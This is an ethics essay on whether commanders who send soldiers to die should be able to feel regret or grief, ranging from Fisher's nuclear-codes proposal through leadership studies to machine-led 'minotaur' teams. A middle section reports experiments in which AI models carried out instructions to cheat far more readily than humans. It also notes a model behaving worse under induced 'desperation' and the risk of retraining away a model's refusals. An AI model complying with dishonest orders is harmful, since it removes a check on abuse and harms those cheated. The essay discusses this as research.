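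A young officer followed the president around with the launch codes in a case. Roger Fisher suggested putting the codes in a capsule beside a volunteer's heart and having the volunteer carry a heavy butcher's knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher wanted him to look at someone and realise what an innocent death is. According to siawyoung's *roger fisher on proxy murder*, Fisher's friends in the Pentagon thought this was a terrible idea because having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and "He might never push the button."

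Fisher's friends at the Pentagon had a point, though people tend to retell the story as a joke at the Pentagon's expense. Nuclear deterrence works only if the enemy believes that the president would retaliate, and a president who had to stab an aide first would be less frightening. Fisher and his friends all expected the knife to make launching much harder. Fisher thought this would stop a president from killing people needlessly, while his friends thought it would stop him from retaliating when he might have to.

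A commander who expects to regret her soldiers' deaths may be slower to cause them, which could prevent needless sacrifices, necessary ones or some of each. Suppose that in a long war an officer considers ordering a hundred sacrifices. Seventy would each save a net forty lives, and the other thirty would each waste twelve. If reluctance stops her from ordering twenty-four of the pointless sacrifices, it saves 288 lives. But if it also stops her from ordering seven of the good ones, 280 lives are lost, and the net gain is only eight. If there were fifty sacrifices of each kind and she held back at the same rates, her reluctance would save 480 lives and lose 200.

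Williams's argument that reluctant politicians do less needless harm depends on how often they are tempted to do such harm and how often their reluctance stops them from doing harm that is necessary. Fisher proposed implanting the nuclear codes in a volunteer, so that the president would have to kill the volunteer with a knife to get them. This would not restrain a president who felt neither horror nor regret.

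### Who gets to lead, and how well

Krakovsky (2012) describes work from that year in which the psychologists Becky Schaumberg and Francis Flynn of Stanford looked for a link between guilt and leadership in ordinary workplaces. They gave people a questionnaire about how they would react to blunders such as spilling wine on a colleague's cream carpet. Guilt-prone people feel bad about what they did and want to put it right, while shame-prone people feel bad about themselves and want to get away.

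Schaumberg and Flynn put strangers together in groups of four or five, without naming a leader, and gave them about an hour for tasks such as planning a marketing campaign. When the members rated one another afterwards, those who had scored highest for guilt-proneness tended to be rated as the leaders. Guilt-proneness predicted this better than extraversion did, and shame-proneness didn't predict it at all. The guilt-prone members seemed to work harder at making sure everyone had a say. Former managers, clients and colleagues of new business students also rated the guilt-prone students as better leaders.

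This is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders with a conscience, but the groups were planning marketing campaigns, and nobody in them had the power to hurt anyone. Another of Schaumberg and Flynn's results is more relevant to the bridge. Guilt-prone managers were more willing to support layoffs that would keep a company profitable, and so were people whom the researchers had temporarily made to feel guilty. Schaumberg thinks these managers felt guilty towards the organisation and wanted to meet its expectations.

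So the capacity for guilt doesn't by itself protect the people whom an order would hurt. A guilt-prone commander might think mostly of the four hundred soldiers she would be failing, or of her superiors, and send the twelve to the bridge sooner than a less guilt-prone colleague would. Fisher seems to have understood this, since his proposal would have made the president face the person he was about to kill instead of just asking him to be conscientious.

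Guilt-prone people may also turn down positions in which they could fail others. Wiltermuth and Cohen (2014), in *I'd Only Let You Down*, note that such people often work harder than their colleagues and lead more effectively. They also argue that guilt-prone people may avoid partners more competent than themselves because they fear contributing less than they receive. If the same fear keeps them out of high command, armies will have to choose generals from people less prone to guilt.

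*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples of people whose psychopathic tendencies had been measured. People with stronger tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they had. They also tended to show less "transformational" leadership, which roughly means inspiring followers and paying attention to their needs. This link was stronger than the other two, but still only moderate. A correlation of about 0.1, which psychologists commonly call weak, accounts for about one per cent of the differences between people.

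*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from nearly 44,000 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits tended to do their jobs less well. But Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggest that leaders can have too little psychopathy as well as too much, because boldness may help someone make a hard decision when fear holds others back. They also report that employees "really, really disliked" psychopathic bosses.

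None of these studies measures the abuse of power very directly. The participants were mostly employees with varying degrees of psychopathic tendencies, rather than clinical psychopaths, and their effectiveness was often judged by other people's opinions of their work. Someone who cheated customers to hit a sales target could score well. Opinions about leaders can also be unfair. Psychopathic tendencies went with slightly higher effectiveness in men and lower effectiveness in women, which Landay and Harms attributed to a double standard.

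### The people who might refuse

A leader who wants to do something wicked usually needs other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on both giving and carrying out dishonest instructions. In the simplest ones, people saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report. Among those who only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest.

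Fisher's complaint about jargon fits these results well. Nobody using the dial had to spell out a lie, just as nobody says "kill ten million people" when approving SIOP Plan One. If a general could set an aim and leave the details to a machine commander, he would still be capable of regret, but that capacity might restrain him less than it does now.

In later experiments, human agents and AI models received instructions that people had written in ordinary language. One task, for which 390 people wrote instructions, used the die again. Another let people hide income from a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of such instructions in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task.

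Köbis and colleagues suggest that moral discomfort deters people from cheating but not machines. That is plausible, but they didn't show that guilt caused the refusals. They asked the people giving instructions about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. Adding a line at the end of the request that flatly prohibited false reports also made the models much more honest. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about machines in use today.

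A simple calculation illustrates why refusals matter. Suppose a would-be tyrant needs ten officials to go along with a crime, and each decides independently. If each has a 40 per cent chance of complying, all ten will do so about once in 9,500 attempts. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the plan succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If the ten are copies of one model that all decide alike, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Real tyrants can replace or threaten people who refuse, so the figure of one in 9,500 for human officials is far too low, but the difference between humans and copies would probably remain large.

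Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave argues that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and that advanced AI could make those soldiers and officials unnecessary. Human Rights Watch raised a similar worry in 2025, arguing that autonomous weapons would lack fear and anger, but also the ordinary human inhibition against killing. It quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks that the mere threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power, much as fear of the police does now.

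The argument is strongest against machines that take orders. A human general with an army of obedient machines would face no refusals, however much he could regret, whereas human soldiers could still refuse a machine general's order to fire on a crowd. A machine in the middle of the chain of command is dangerous mainly because a human officer in the same post might have refused to pass the order on. The twelve at the bridge help check their commander, at least when they can see that an order is criminal. They are a much weaker check on a wasteful order, because it looks the same as a necessary one from the riverbank.

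Anthropic wants Claude to supply some of the missing refusals. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse similar requests even from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, observes that people normally reserve this treatment for beings with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors whose consciences deserve respect. But protesters are just as safe if the machine refuses without having a conscience, so they have more reason to ask whether somebody could remove the refusal. A dictator can sack an officer who won't shoot, but he can't easily change the officer's mind overnight. If he controlled a model's training, he might be able to change every copy of the model that quickly.

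People, too, sometimes refuse orders for reasons other than conscience. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup soon collapsed. Some apparently dreaded a massacre, but they also had good reason to wonder who would be blamed for it.

### Soldiers who have lost friends

At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese villagers, mostly old men, women and children. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, note that the company responsible had already suffered dozens of casualties. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw the killing, landed, and argued with the lieutenant in charge. He then went to get some of the villagers out of a bunker, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers or on him.

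One could read Thompson's part in this as evidence that feeling restrains people, and the company's part as evidence that it does the opposite. Losing friends had probably made some of the soldiers want revenge, but thousands of other soldiers lost friends and did not take part in a massacre.

Surveys give a rougher but broader picture. The US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) asked troops in Iraq about ethics for the first time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed symptoms of poor mental health were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those who reported little anger. More than sixty per cent of the troops knew somebody who had been killed or badly injured in the war.

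The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports that 10 per cent of the troops overall said they had mistreated civilians or damaged property, so even among the angriest, most did not report doing either. It also reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. An official in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* called anger a normal reaction to seeing friends die and praised the troops for not acting on it. That praise fits most of the troops, but not the tenth who reported mistreating civilians or damaging property.

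The survey cannot show that anger caused the mistreatment, because heavy combat makes people angry and also gives them more chances to hurt civilians. Among soldiers in Iraq who later took ethics training, the amount of combat they had seen best predicted misconduct, and post-traumatic stress did not improve the prediction once researchers had taken combat into account. After the training, the share reporting needless damage to private property fell from 13.6 to 5 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. Other things in the war may also have changed, but the result suggests that officers can restrain angry soldiers without reducing their capacity for anger.

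Anger also differs from regret in that it is directed at the enemy rather than at the soldier's own choices. The survey gives some support to Ronald Arkin's case for unemotional weapons where anger is concerned, but none for leaving out regret. But the two may be hard to separate in people, because an officer who cared too little about the twelve to want to avenge them might also care too little to regret sending them.

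Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone could one day do what Thompson did. It might send the soldiers pictures of the civilians they were about to shoot, report the soldiers to headquarters or even threaten to fire on them. A drone that soldiers couldn't ignore would in effect be commanding them, and Probasco and Jang don't go so far as to recommend one. But an order to stop killing people seems to need much less authority than an order to go and die, and it's hard to believe that Calley's soldiers would have been entitled to ignore the drone just because it felt nothing.

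### Holding on and holding back

Regret can distort a commander's decisions without making her angry at anyone. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play executives and give research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how that division had done and got another 20 million dollars to divide between the two. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it about 13 million on average, clearly more than students who had picked a successful division or inherited somebody else's choice. Staw thought they were trying to justify themselves. Psychologists now call this escalation of commitment. A commander who has lost eight soldiers may similarly send eight more so that the first eight won't have died for nothing.

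Anticipated regret can make this worse. Kin Fai Ellick Wong and Jessica Kwong reported in 2007 that people were more likely to continue a failing project when they expected to regret pulling out, beyond the effect of having been responsible for it. But Gillian Ku found in 2008 that people who regretted having escalated were less likely to escalate the next time. These experiments used stories and small stakes, so they don't show which effect is larger in war. They do suggest that regret over the last battle affects a commander differently from the regret she expects to feel if she gives up on this one.

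A commander who felt no regret might find it easier to accept that nothing she did next would bring back the eight dead soldiers, and to ask only whether sending more would do any good. That would be an advantage, provided that she still learned something from the eight deaths about the enemy's strength.

Fisher's friends were worried about leaders who don't act at all. When every option is bad, people can keep reconsidering the same choices and asking for more information until some of the choices are no longer available. Laurence Alison and Neil Shortland, psychologists who study decisions under pressure, call this "decision inertia". Alison and his colleagues observed it in emergency commanders during a simulated air disaster. *Conflict* (2019), by Shortland, Alison and Joseph Moran, draws on interviews with soldiers about their hardest decisions. At the bridge, a commander might spend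 so long trying to spare the twelve that the enemy reaches the four hundred.

These interviews are vivid evidence that delay happens, but they are about people's worst decisions, so we can't infer from them how often it happens. It also isn't always obvious afterwards whether a delay was a mistake. Regret is only one reason commanders hesitate. They worry about inquiries and their careers, and an officer who felt no regret but knew she could be punished would still have those worries. Anyone who prefers commanders without regret because they act quickly should therefore also be uneasy about holding them to account.

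The best-known evidence in favour of fearless leaders comes from American presidents. Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) used personality ratings from 121 biographers and other experts to estimate the "fearless dominance" of the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. This trait combines social boldness with freedom from anxiety, and some psychologists count it as part of psychopathy. Presidents with more of it, such as Theodore Roosevelt, tended to get better ratings from historians for overall performance and for handling crises, though the correlations were modest. Presidents who scored high on the impulsive and antisocial traits of psychopathy did no better overall and were more likely to tolerate unethical behaviour in their subordinates.

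The experts knew how each presidency had turned out, so they may have remembered successful presidents as bold. A larger problem is that fearless people can feel plenty of guilt. Some critics of Lilienfeld's work doubt that fearless dominance is part of psychopathy at all, and workplace studies such as *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace* (Smith, 2013) have looked at boldness separately from psychopathy's other components. The study of presidents gives voters some reason to want a leader who stays calm in a crisis, but no reason to want one who wouldn't regret causing it.

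### Feeling terrible and carrying on

In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler spoke to SS generals at Posen, in occupied Poland, about the murder of the Jews. He said most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. He told them that going through with this and staying decent had made them hard.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the speech in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He thought Himmler felt some natural sympathy for the victims but overrode it because he believed that was his duty. Bennett contrasted him with Huck Finn, whose sympathy for Jim leads him to help Jim escape from slavery, even though he sincerely believes he is robbing Jim's owner and feels guilty about it.

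Guilt doesn't always restrain the abuse of power, because it enforces whatever morality a person has. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape slavery, and his guilt pushes him to hand Jim over. Himmler believed that morality required him to murder people, so a stronger conscience would only have made him more thorough. Walzer could reply that Himmler lacked the guilt that matters, since he didn't believe he was doing wrong. That is surely right, but it means that a commander needs sound moral beliefs as well as a capacity for guilt, and that much of the restraint comes from the beliefs.

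Bennett took a more favourable view of feeling, arguing that people should check their principles against their sympathies from time to time because bad principles can survive any amount of reasoning. His third character is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who defended the eternal torment of sinners and, as Bennett read him, showed no pity for them. Edwards killed nobody, but Bennett called his morality worse than Himmler's because Edwards seemed to have no sympathy left that might have opposed it. A commander without sympathy could still compare her principles with one another or listen to objections, but she would lack one independent source of doubt.

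The SS gives reason to doubt that regret is a reliable restraint, because it eased its members' distress and kept killing. After Himmler watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941, his officers looked for methods that would be easier on the killers, and they began using gas vans later that year. This was the reverse of Fisher's proposal, because the organisation moved the killing further away so that fewer people would have to feel it. Hannah Arendt argued in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* that Himmler also taught the killers to pity themselves for the horrible things they had to see, instead of thinking about the horrible things they were doing to people.

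Israelis have a phrase, "shooting and crying", for a much milder version of this complaint. After the 1967 war, a group of young kibbutz members published conversations, translated into English as *The Seventh Day*, in which soldiers described their shame and sorrow over what they had seen and done. Critics of such confessions say they let soldiers keep thinking of themselves as good people while the army keeps doing the same things. The journalist Gideon Levy made a similar objection to *Waltz with Bashir* (2008), an animated film in which an Israeli veteran tries to recover his memories of the war in Lebanon.

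The critics are right that sorrow isn't enough, but they can't know that the same soldiers would have behaved as well without it. Some soldiers who were troubled by their service did change their conduct. In 2002 several hundred Israeli reservists signed a letter refusing to serve in the occupied territories. Nobody has compared them with similar soldiers who felt no regret, and it is hard to see how anyone could. To judge whether a general's regret does any good, an army could at least check whether her next orders are different.

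### An agent without ambition, fear or anger

Most of these studies are about people whose lack of guilt comes with other traits. Psychopathy questionnaires also measure impulsiveness, recklessness and manipulation of others, so a psychopathic manager may do badly because he is impulsive. Landay's results would be a poor guide to the behavior of a machine that lacked regret but also lacked vanity, impatience and a temper, and would probably make it look worse than it was.

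Studies of people who lack regret could make an agent without regret look safer than it is. A psychopath may behave himself because he doesn't want to go to prison, and an ambitious officer may refuse to massacre protesters because he expects the government to fall. An agent that feared nothing and wanted nothing for itself would lack these selfish motives for restraint. No study of human beings can show what happens when both those motives and regret are absent, because no human being lacks both.

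An agent can also take part in an abuse of power without being ambitious. The models in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues had nothing to gain from a few extra cents, yet they cheated more readily than people who did. Only whoever wrote the instructions was greedy. A machine commander with no interest in glory could likewise waste the twelve for a general who wanted it, unless something in the machine made it object.

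A machine may also have these motives even if nobody meant to put them there. Anthropic's model behaved worse when researchers strengthened its pattern for desperation, and people too do many of their worst things out of desperation rather than ambition. An army would have to find out how a particular machine behaved when it was about to fail, and whether it would accept losing the bridge.

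## Whether people sent to die are owed a commander who can grieve

A machine could give orders as good as the best human general's, stay steady when it is about to fail, and give up the bridge when it ought to, and still be the wrong thing to put in command. Some soldiers might still object to dying on its orders, because they may think that whoever sends people to their deaths should be someone who can mind losing them.

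### What soldiers give and what they get

In *Profession of Arms*, the British general Hackett (1962) described soldiers as having "unlimited liability". He thought that everyone who becomes a soldier accepts an unwritten clause that lets the group ask almost anything of them, including their lives. Other jobs are dangerous too, but a trawlerman who refuses to sail into a storm risks only his job, whereas a soldier cannot resign when ordered into battle. Hackett doubted that the clause could easily be reconciled with conscription, presumably because conscripts never agreed to it.

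If there is an unwritten contract, the other side must have promised something. According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an Australian article, society repays soldiers' sacrifice with autonomy, esteem and trust, as long as the military stays competent and upright. Most of the twelve will die before they can enjoy any esteem, so what they get in return has to come largely from the person who commands them.

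In *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility*, Walzer (1981) described an officer as responsible upward, to his superiors and finally to the citizens, for trying to win. The officer is also responsible downward, to every soldier he commands. He must keep his soldiers' risks as low as he can, give up battles that cannot be won, and avoid seeking victories that are not worth the losses. If he is careless with their lives, they have every right to blame him.

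A commander who cannot grieve could do everything on that list. But Walzer traces the strain between the two responsibilities to "the regret that officers must feel" because they fight with human beings, to whom they are morally connected. He doesn't consider an officer who feels no regret, though the rest of his argument suggests that this officer would keep his authority. Walzer thinks an officer has a right to order a sacrifice as long as he does his best to limit it. Walzer finds the attacks on the Western Front in the First World War close to insane, yet he condemns only the officers who prepared carelessly or would not admit failure.

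The twelve soldiers might be owed a commander who can grieve and still have a duty to obey one who can't. An army that pays its soldiers a month late wrongs them, but the late pay doesn't entitle them to abandon the bridge. If the capacity for grief is like pay, the twelve have a grievance against whoever appointed the unfeeling commander, but they still have to obey her. Anyone who thinks her order doesn't bind them has to show that the capacity for grief is more like her commission, without which she would have no authority over them.

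### Shared risk and shared grief

Soldiers complain more often that their leaders are safe than that their leaders are cold. In *The Chickenhawk Syndrome* (2009), the philosopher Cheyney Ryan made a similar complaint about American politicians who call for sacrifices in war that they and their families avoid. Under his "Murtha test", named after the congressman Jack Murtha, people should endorse a war only if they would be willing to fight and even die in it, or to have their loved ones do so (as reported in van der Linden, 2010, *From Combat Boots to Civilian Shoes*). Ryan thinks supporters of a war who fail the test are hypocrites and freeloaders.

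Van der Linden replies that people who eat fish are not freeloading on fishermen, provided they pay a fair price. Ryan answers that a war is fought in everyone's name, and that soldiers, unlike firefighters, can be ordered to do things that are certain to kill them. Van der Linden thinks this exaggerates the danger of modern American soldiering. In 2007, during the Iraq war, hostile action and accidents killed about 100 of every 100,000 Americans on active duty. The next year, 129 of every 100,000 American fishing workers died on the job.

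Those figures are a good answer to the claim that soldiering is always far deadlier than other work, but not to Ryan's point about orders. The military average includes cooks in Kansas as well as infantry in Baghdad, and fishermen, unlike soldiers, are never ordered to die so that others can get home. It is harder to say what Ryan's argument requires in practice. According to E-International Relations' *Author profile*, a later article of his finds the argument's institutional implications less clear than its moral impulse.

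A machine that placed no value on its own survival would pass the Murtha test too easily, because it would be willing to be destroyed at the bridge and would lose nothing it valued. If the army kept a copy, the machine might not even be destroyed. It also has no loved ones to send. Requiring commanders to share their soldiers' risks would therefore exclude machines that have nothing to lose, but also a human general who directs the battle from another continent. She has accepted the same unlimited liability as the twelve, and her superiors could in theory send her to join them. In this battle, though, she is safe and can share only grief with them.

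Neither kind of sharing guarantees good orders. Hackett describes the second day of the battle of Loos, in September 1915, when about 10,000 British soldiers walked up an open slope towards uncut barbed wire. More than 8,000 of them were killed or wounded in three and a half hours, and the Germans stopped shooting at the survivors out of compassion. Three British divisional commanders also lost their lives in the battle, so not all senior officers were safely behind the lines. Hackett blames such disasters mainly on generals who did not understand the weapons of their time. He also quotes Siegfried Sassoon's poem about a cheerful general whose plan of attack kills the men who rather like him.

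Grief did not stop the attacks either. The British prime minister, H. H. Asquith, was devastated when his eldest son was killed on the Somme in September 1916, but the battle went on for another two months.

This doesn't count against the view that the twelve are owed a commander who can grieve, because that view is supposed to hold even when grief doesn't change the orders. But its defenders then have to explain what else grief changes.

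### Machines in charge of people

Military planners usually imagine people directing robots. The defence analyst Paul Scharre compares such teams to centaurs, with a human head on a powerful animal body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many teams to resemble the bull-headed minotaur instead, with a machine as the head and people as the body.

Their main reason is that AI is better at thinking than robots are at moving. A computer can combine satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted signals to pick a target, but an army still needs people to haul ammunition through mud or clear a building. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software decides where to store each product, and staff could not find anything without the handheld devices that show them where to go.

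Sparrow and Henschke think armies could end up with machine commanders without ever deciding to appoint them. A soldier's headset might begin by suggesting which figures are threats. People tend to trust a system that has usually been right, and if it does see more than they do, a soldier who ignores it endangers everyone nearby. Soldiers would gradually come to treat its advice as orders. The twelve might end up at the bridge because a screen recommended it and no lieutenant dared to disagree.

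There would also be good moral reasons to let this happen. Machine direction could reduce deaths from friendly fire, find the enemy's guns before they fire, and help the side with a just cause to win. Suppose 500 people would die in a campaign under human generals and 400 under a machine. A rule that only those who can grieve may command would then lead to 100 more deaths, which would be hard to justify to the families on the grounds that the commander grieved.

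Sparrow and Henschke consider several objections. One draws on Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, since it is difficult to see how a machine could show soldiers the respect this requires. Another is the republican worry about arbitrary power, which seems worse if whoever holds the power cannot give and ask for reasons. They reply that much the same objections apply to human command. Soldiers who enlist agree to be used for larger purposes, they are arguably subject to their superiors' arbitrary power, and military necessity sometimes requires orders that no commander could justify by appeal to the soldiers' own interests.

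They are less sure how to answer the objection that putting people under machines expresses the idea that machines are more important, or at least better. But taking orders from someone doesn't usually imply that she is worth more. A surgeon flying a plane may have to obey an air traffic controller, and nobody thinks less of surgeons for it. An army that adopted a machine commander because fewer soldiers were lost under it could say it was putting their lives ahead of its generals' pride.

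What the arrangement expresses would depend on the details. Sparrow and Henschke imagine an AI general that uses people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful unmanned system. If the twelve had to hold the bridge so that four hundred robots could withdraw, they could reasonably feel insulted, unless those robots were going to save many people the next day. They would also have good reason to feel insulted if the government put conscripts under machines and kept human officers for the regiments in which ministers' children served.

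### What caring about soldiers involves

After setting out the moral case for machine-led teams, Sparrow and Henschke raise the worry that machines might not care enough, or in the right way, or at all, about the people they command. They then divide it into a worry that machines will risk lives unnecessarily, which evidence could settle, and a worry about machines risking lives at all. Neither is quite the worry about caring, because a machine might risk lives only when necessary, and have the right to do so, and still not care about anyone.

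Their reply to the Kantian objection is also incomplete. It shows that human commanders sometimes treat soldiers as mere tools. But a human commander who does this could have treated them better, and her soldiers can reproach her for failing to. If a machine can treat soldiers only as tools, putting it in command means they will always be treated that way.

The inability to grieve could be part of what makes the difference. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves both believing that it is valuable and being open to certain emotions about it, such as distress at its loss. Someone might know that a painting is a masterpiece, insure it and keep it out of the sun, yet not mind if it burned. On Scheffler's view, she doesn't value the painting. A commander who could not grieve might likewise believe that soldiers' lives are valuable, and take excellent care of the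 soldiers, without valuing them.

This is probably the best argument that the twelve are owed a commander who can grieve, but it is weaker for generals than for lieutenants. A general with 50,000 troops has never met the twelve and cannot value each of them as a friend would. She may be sad when she reads the casualty list, about as a decent stranger would be. A lieutenant knows which of them has a new baby, though even she has to keep some distance, and Hackett advises young officers to temper their warmth towards their men with some detachment. If grief is what matters, replacing the lieutenant with a machine would be worse than replacing the general.

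Sparrow seems to lean the other way about which decisions to hand over. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Paul Lushenko and Adam Henschke, he doubts that armies should give an AI an instruction as broad as winning a war. He also says that computers will not be "wracked by regret" and will be unable to explain to a grieving relative why her son came home in a body bag. These are different shortcomings, since a machine might explain the order truthfully and in detail, and the relative might find the explanation unbearable because the machine felt no regret.

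In The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, the military ethicist Anthony Pfaff accepts that, so far, only persons can show respect to other persons. A machine judge, for instance, cannot put itself in the defendant's place and find a reason for mercy that nobody had listed beforehand. But Pfaff thinks people can show respect by choosing to use a machine. He borrows Arthur Applbaum's principle that someone acts for a person's sake if she follows a rule that sometimes benefits that person and never makes them worse off.

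Pfaff writes about the people weapons might kill, and the principle is harder to apply to the people a machine commands. Suppose a human general's plan would kill 20 of the 412 soldiers at the river, and a machine's plan would kill 12. Before anyone knows who will be picked, the machine's plan lowers each soldier's chance of dying from about 5 per cent to about 3. But some of the 12 it picks might have survived under the general, and they would be worse off under the machine. They had good reason to accept the system before they knew who would be picked. The disagreement is about whether that reason is enough once they have been.

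### What people want from those who decide

Psychologists have some evidence about whom people trust to make sacrifices, although very little of it comes from soldiers. Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro reported in 2013 that people judge others partly by how quickly they make a decision. In one experiment, participants read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Deciding quickly made a man who kept the wallet seem worse and a man who handed it in seem better. The participants took speed as a sign that he had no doubts.

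By that reasoning, soldiers who are sure an order is right should be pleased to get it quickly. But holding the bridge is not as obviously right as returning a wallet, and the soldiers can't check the order. They may take a quick decision to mean that their commander gave little weight to their lives. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found something similar in 2016, using versions of the dilemma in which a person can kill one stranger to save five. Participants generally trusted people who refused to kill the one more than people who would, and handed them more money in a game that depended on trust. Those who favoured the sacrifice seemed more trustworthy if they had found the decision difficult.

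In 2021 Everett and colleagues put similar questions about leaders to nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries, using pandemic dilemmas such as whether to reserve scarce ventilators for younger patients. People trusted leaders less if they favoured sacrificing some to save more, and trusted them more if they wanted to send medicine wherever it would do the most good, even abroad. The unregretting commander may therefore start at a disadvantage, but part of it comes from the order itself, which the regretting commander also gives.

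People may also expect different things of machines than of humans. Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one miner to save four. Yet in nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people did not want machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving or war, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they believed machines cannot fully think or feel. This is consistent with wanting a commander who can grieve, but the participants may have cared more about the ability to think than the ability to feel.

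In 2013, Derek Cormier and colleagues tested obedience by asking volunteers to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. When the volunteers tried to stop, an experimenter urged them to go on. Twelve of the 14 supervised by a human kept going to the end, as did six of the 13 supervised by a small robot. In 2025, Konrad Maj and colleagues reported a smaller gap in a similar task, in which about 63 per cent of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. Robots evidently have some authority over bored people who don't have to obey, but it would be rash to infer much from this about frightened people.

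In the podcast, Lushenko says that he and Sparrow asked American military cadets about AI in war and found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust the AI used for strategic decisions. This doesn't settle much, because, as Henschke points out, people can trust something that doesn't deserve it. Sparrow adds that people who grow up with a technology may stop noticing what they have lost to it. Soldiers who had never had a human commander might not miss one, either because there was nothing worth missing or because they didn't know what they lacked.

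### Betrayal by leaders

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, thought that bad leadership had done many of them lasting harm, which he called moral injury. He meant a betrayal of what is right, in a high-stakes situation, by someone with legitimate authority, though other researchers now use the term for the effects of doing or witnessing something one believes is wrong. In *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994), Shay compared his patients with Achilles, who stops fighting for the Greeks after his commander, Agamemnon, dishonours him.

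One of Shay's patients had been in a team that opened fire at night on boats supposedly unloading weapons. At daybreak they saw that they had killed fishermen and children. Their superiors told them not to worry about it and wanted to give the unit a commendation. A commander who grieved would hardly have done that, but neither would one who felt nothing and told the truth. The veteran seems to have been hurt because the people in charge refused to admit that anything terrible had happened, though they were presumably as capable of grief as anyone.

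Many soldiers under human command already feel betrayed. In a survey of 564 American combat veterans that Blair Wisco and colleagues published in 2017, about a quarter reported feeling betrayed by leaders, comrades or people outside the military. A machine that never lied about casualties or protected its own career might betray fewer soldiers. It might not even be able to betray them in the full sense, since soldiers who expect nothing personal from their commander have less to be let down about.

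They could still feel betrayed by the people who appointed it. A soldier who lost her friends at the bridge might accept that the order was right and still be furious that no human had been willing to give it. Asquith and the generals at Loos at least put their names to what they did. Her anger would be at leaders who avoid a burden and leave others to die, which is close to Ryan's complaint. A government could partly answer it by making a minister approve the order and face the families.

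### What the bereaved want afterwards

In *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, MacKenzie tries to explain why people want regret even from someone who did nothing wrong. She discusses Nick Flynn, who tripped on his shoelace in a Cambridge museum in 2006 and smashed some valuable Chinese vases. In her fictional version of the story, onlookers would tell Nick not to blame himself, but would think less of him if he didn't blame himself. Philosophers have struggled to explain how both reactions can be reasonable. MacKenzie thinks they are moves in a social practice much like etiquette, which has a wedding guest apologise for his clothes even when an airline has lost his luggage.

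On her view, the practice exists because blameless disasters leave victims with nobody to be angry at. When Williams's lorry driver accepts the part of the "bad guy", he gives the child's parents someone to resent and perhaps eventually forgive. He also shows that he is willing to be uncomfortable for their sake. If he refused to apologise because the accident was not his fault, he would be right about the fault but would withhold something only he could give.

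The families of the twelve are in a similar position if the order was correct. They can't reasonably say that the commander should have chosen otherwise, but they may want her to come to the house so they can shout at her. A machine could record their anger, but it would not be uncomfortable, so it would be giving up nothing for them. Forgiving it would also be odd, because forgiveness normally makes a difference to the person forgiven.

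MacKenzie's account is about accidents, so, like other arguments from the lorry driver, it needs adjusting for an officer who knew what she was doing. If anything, the families' claim on her is stronger, since she picked the twelve. But the account supports a duty that begins after the deaths. It explains why the commander owes the families something, and it doesn't show that the soldiers could have ignored her order because she would be unable to fulfil that duty.

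### Grief for show

An army could respond by making its machine act sad, giving it a halting voice and having it learn the soldiers' names. Since people distrust those who sacrifice others too easily, the army might also add a four-minute pause before the order, although the machine had decided in a second. Companies have found that similar displays can appeal to customers. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton reported in 2011 that people could prefer waiting while a travel website listed the airlines it was searching to getting the same results at once.

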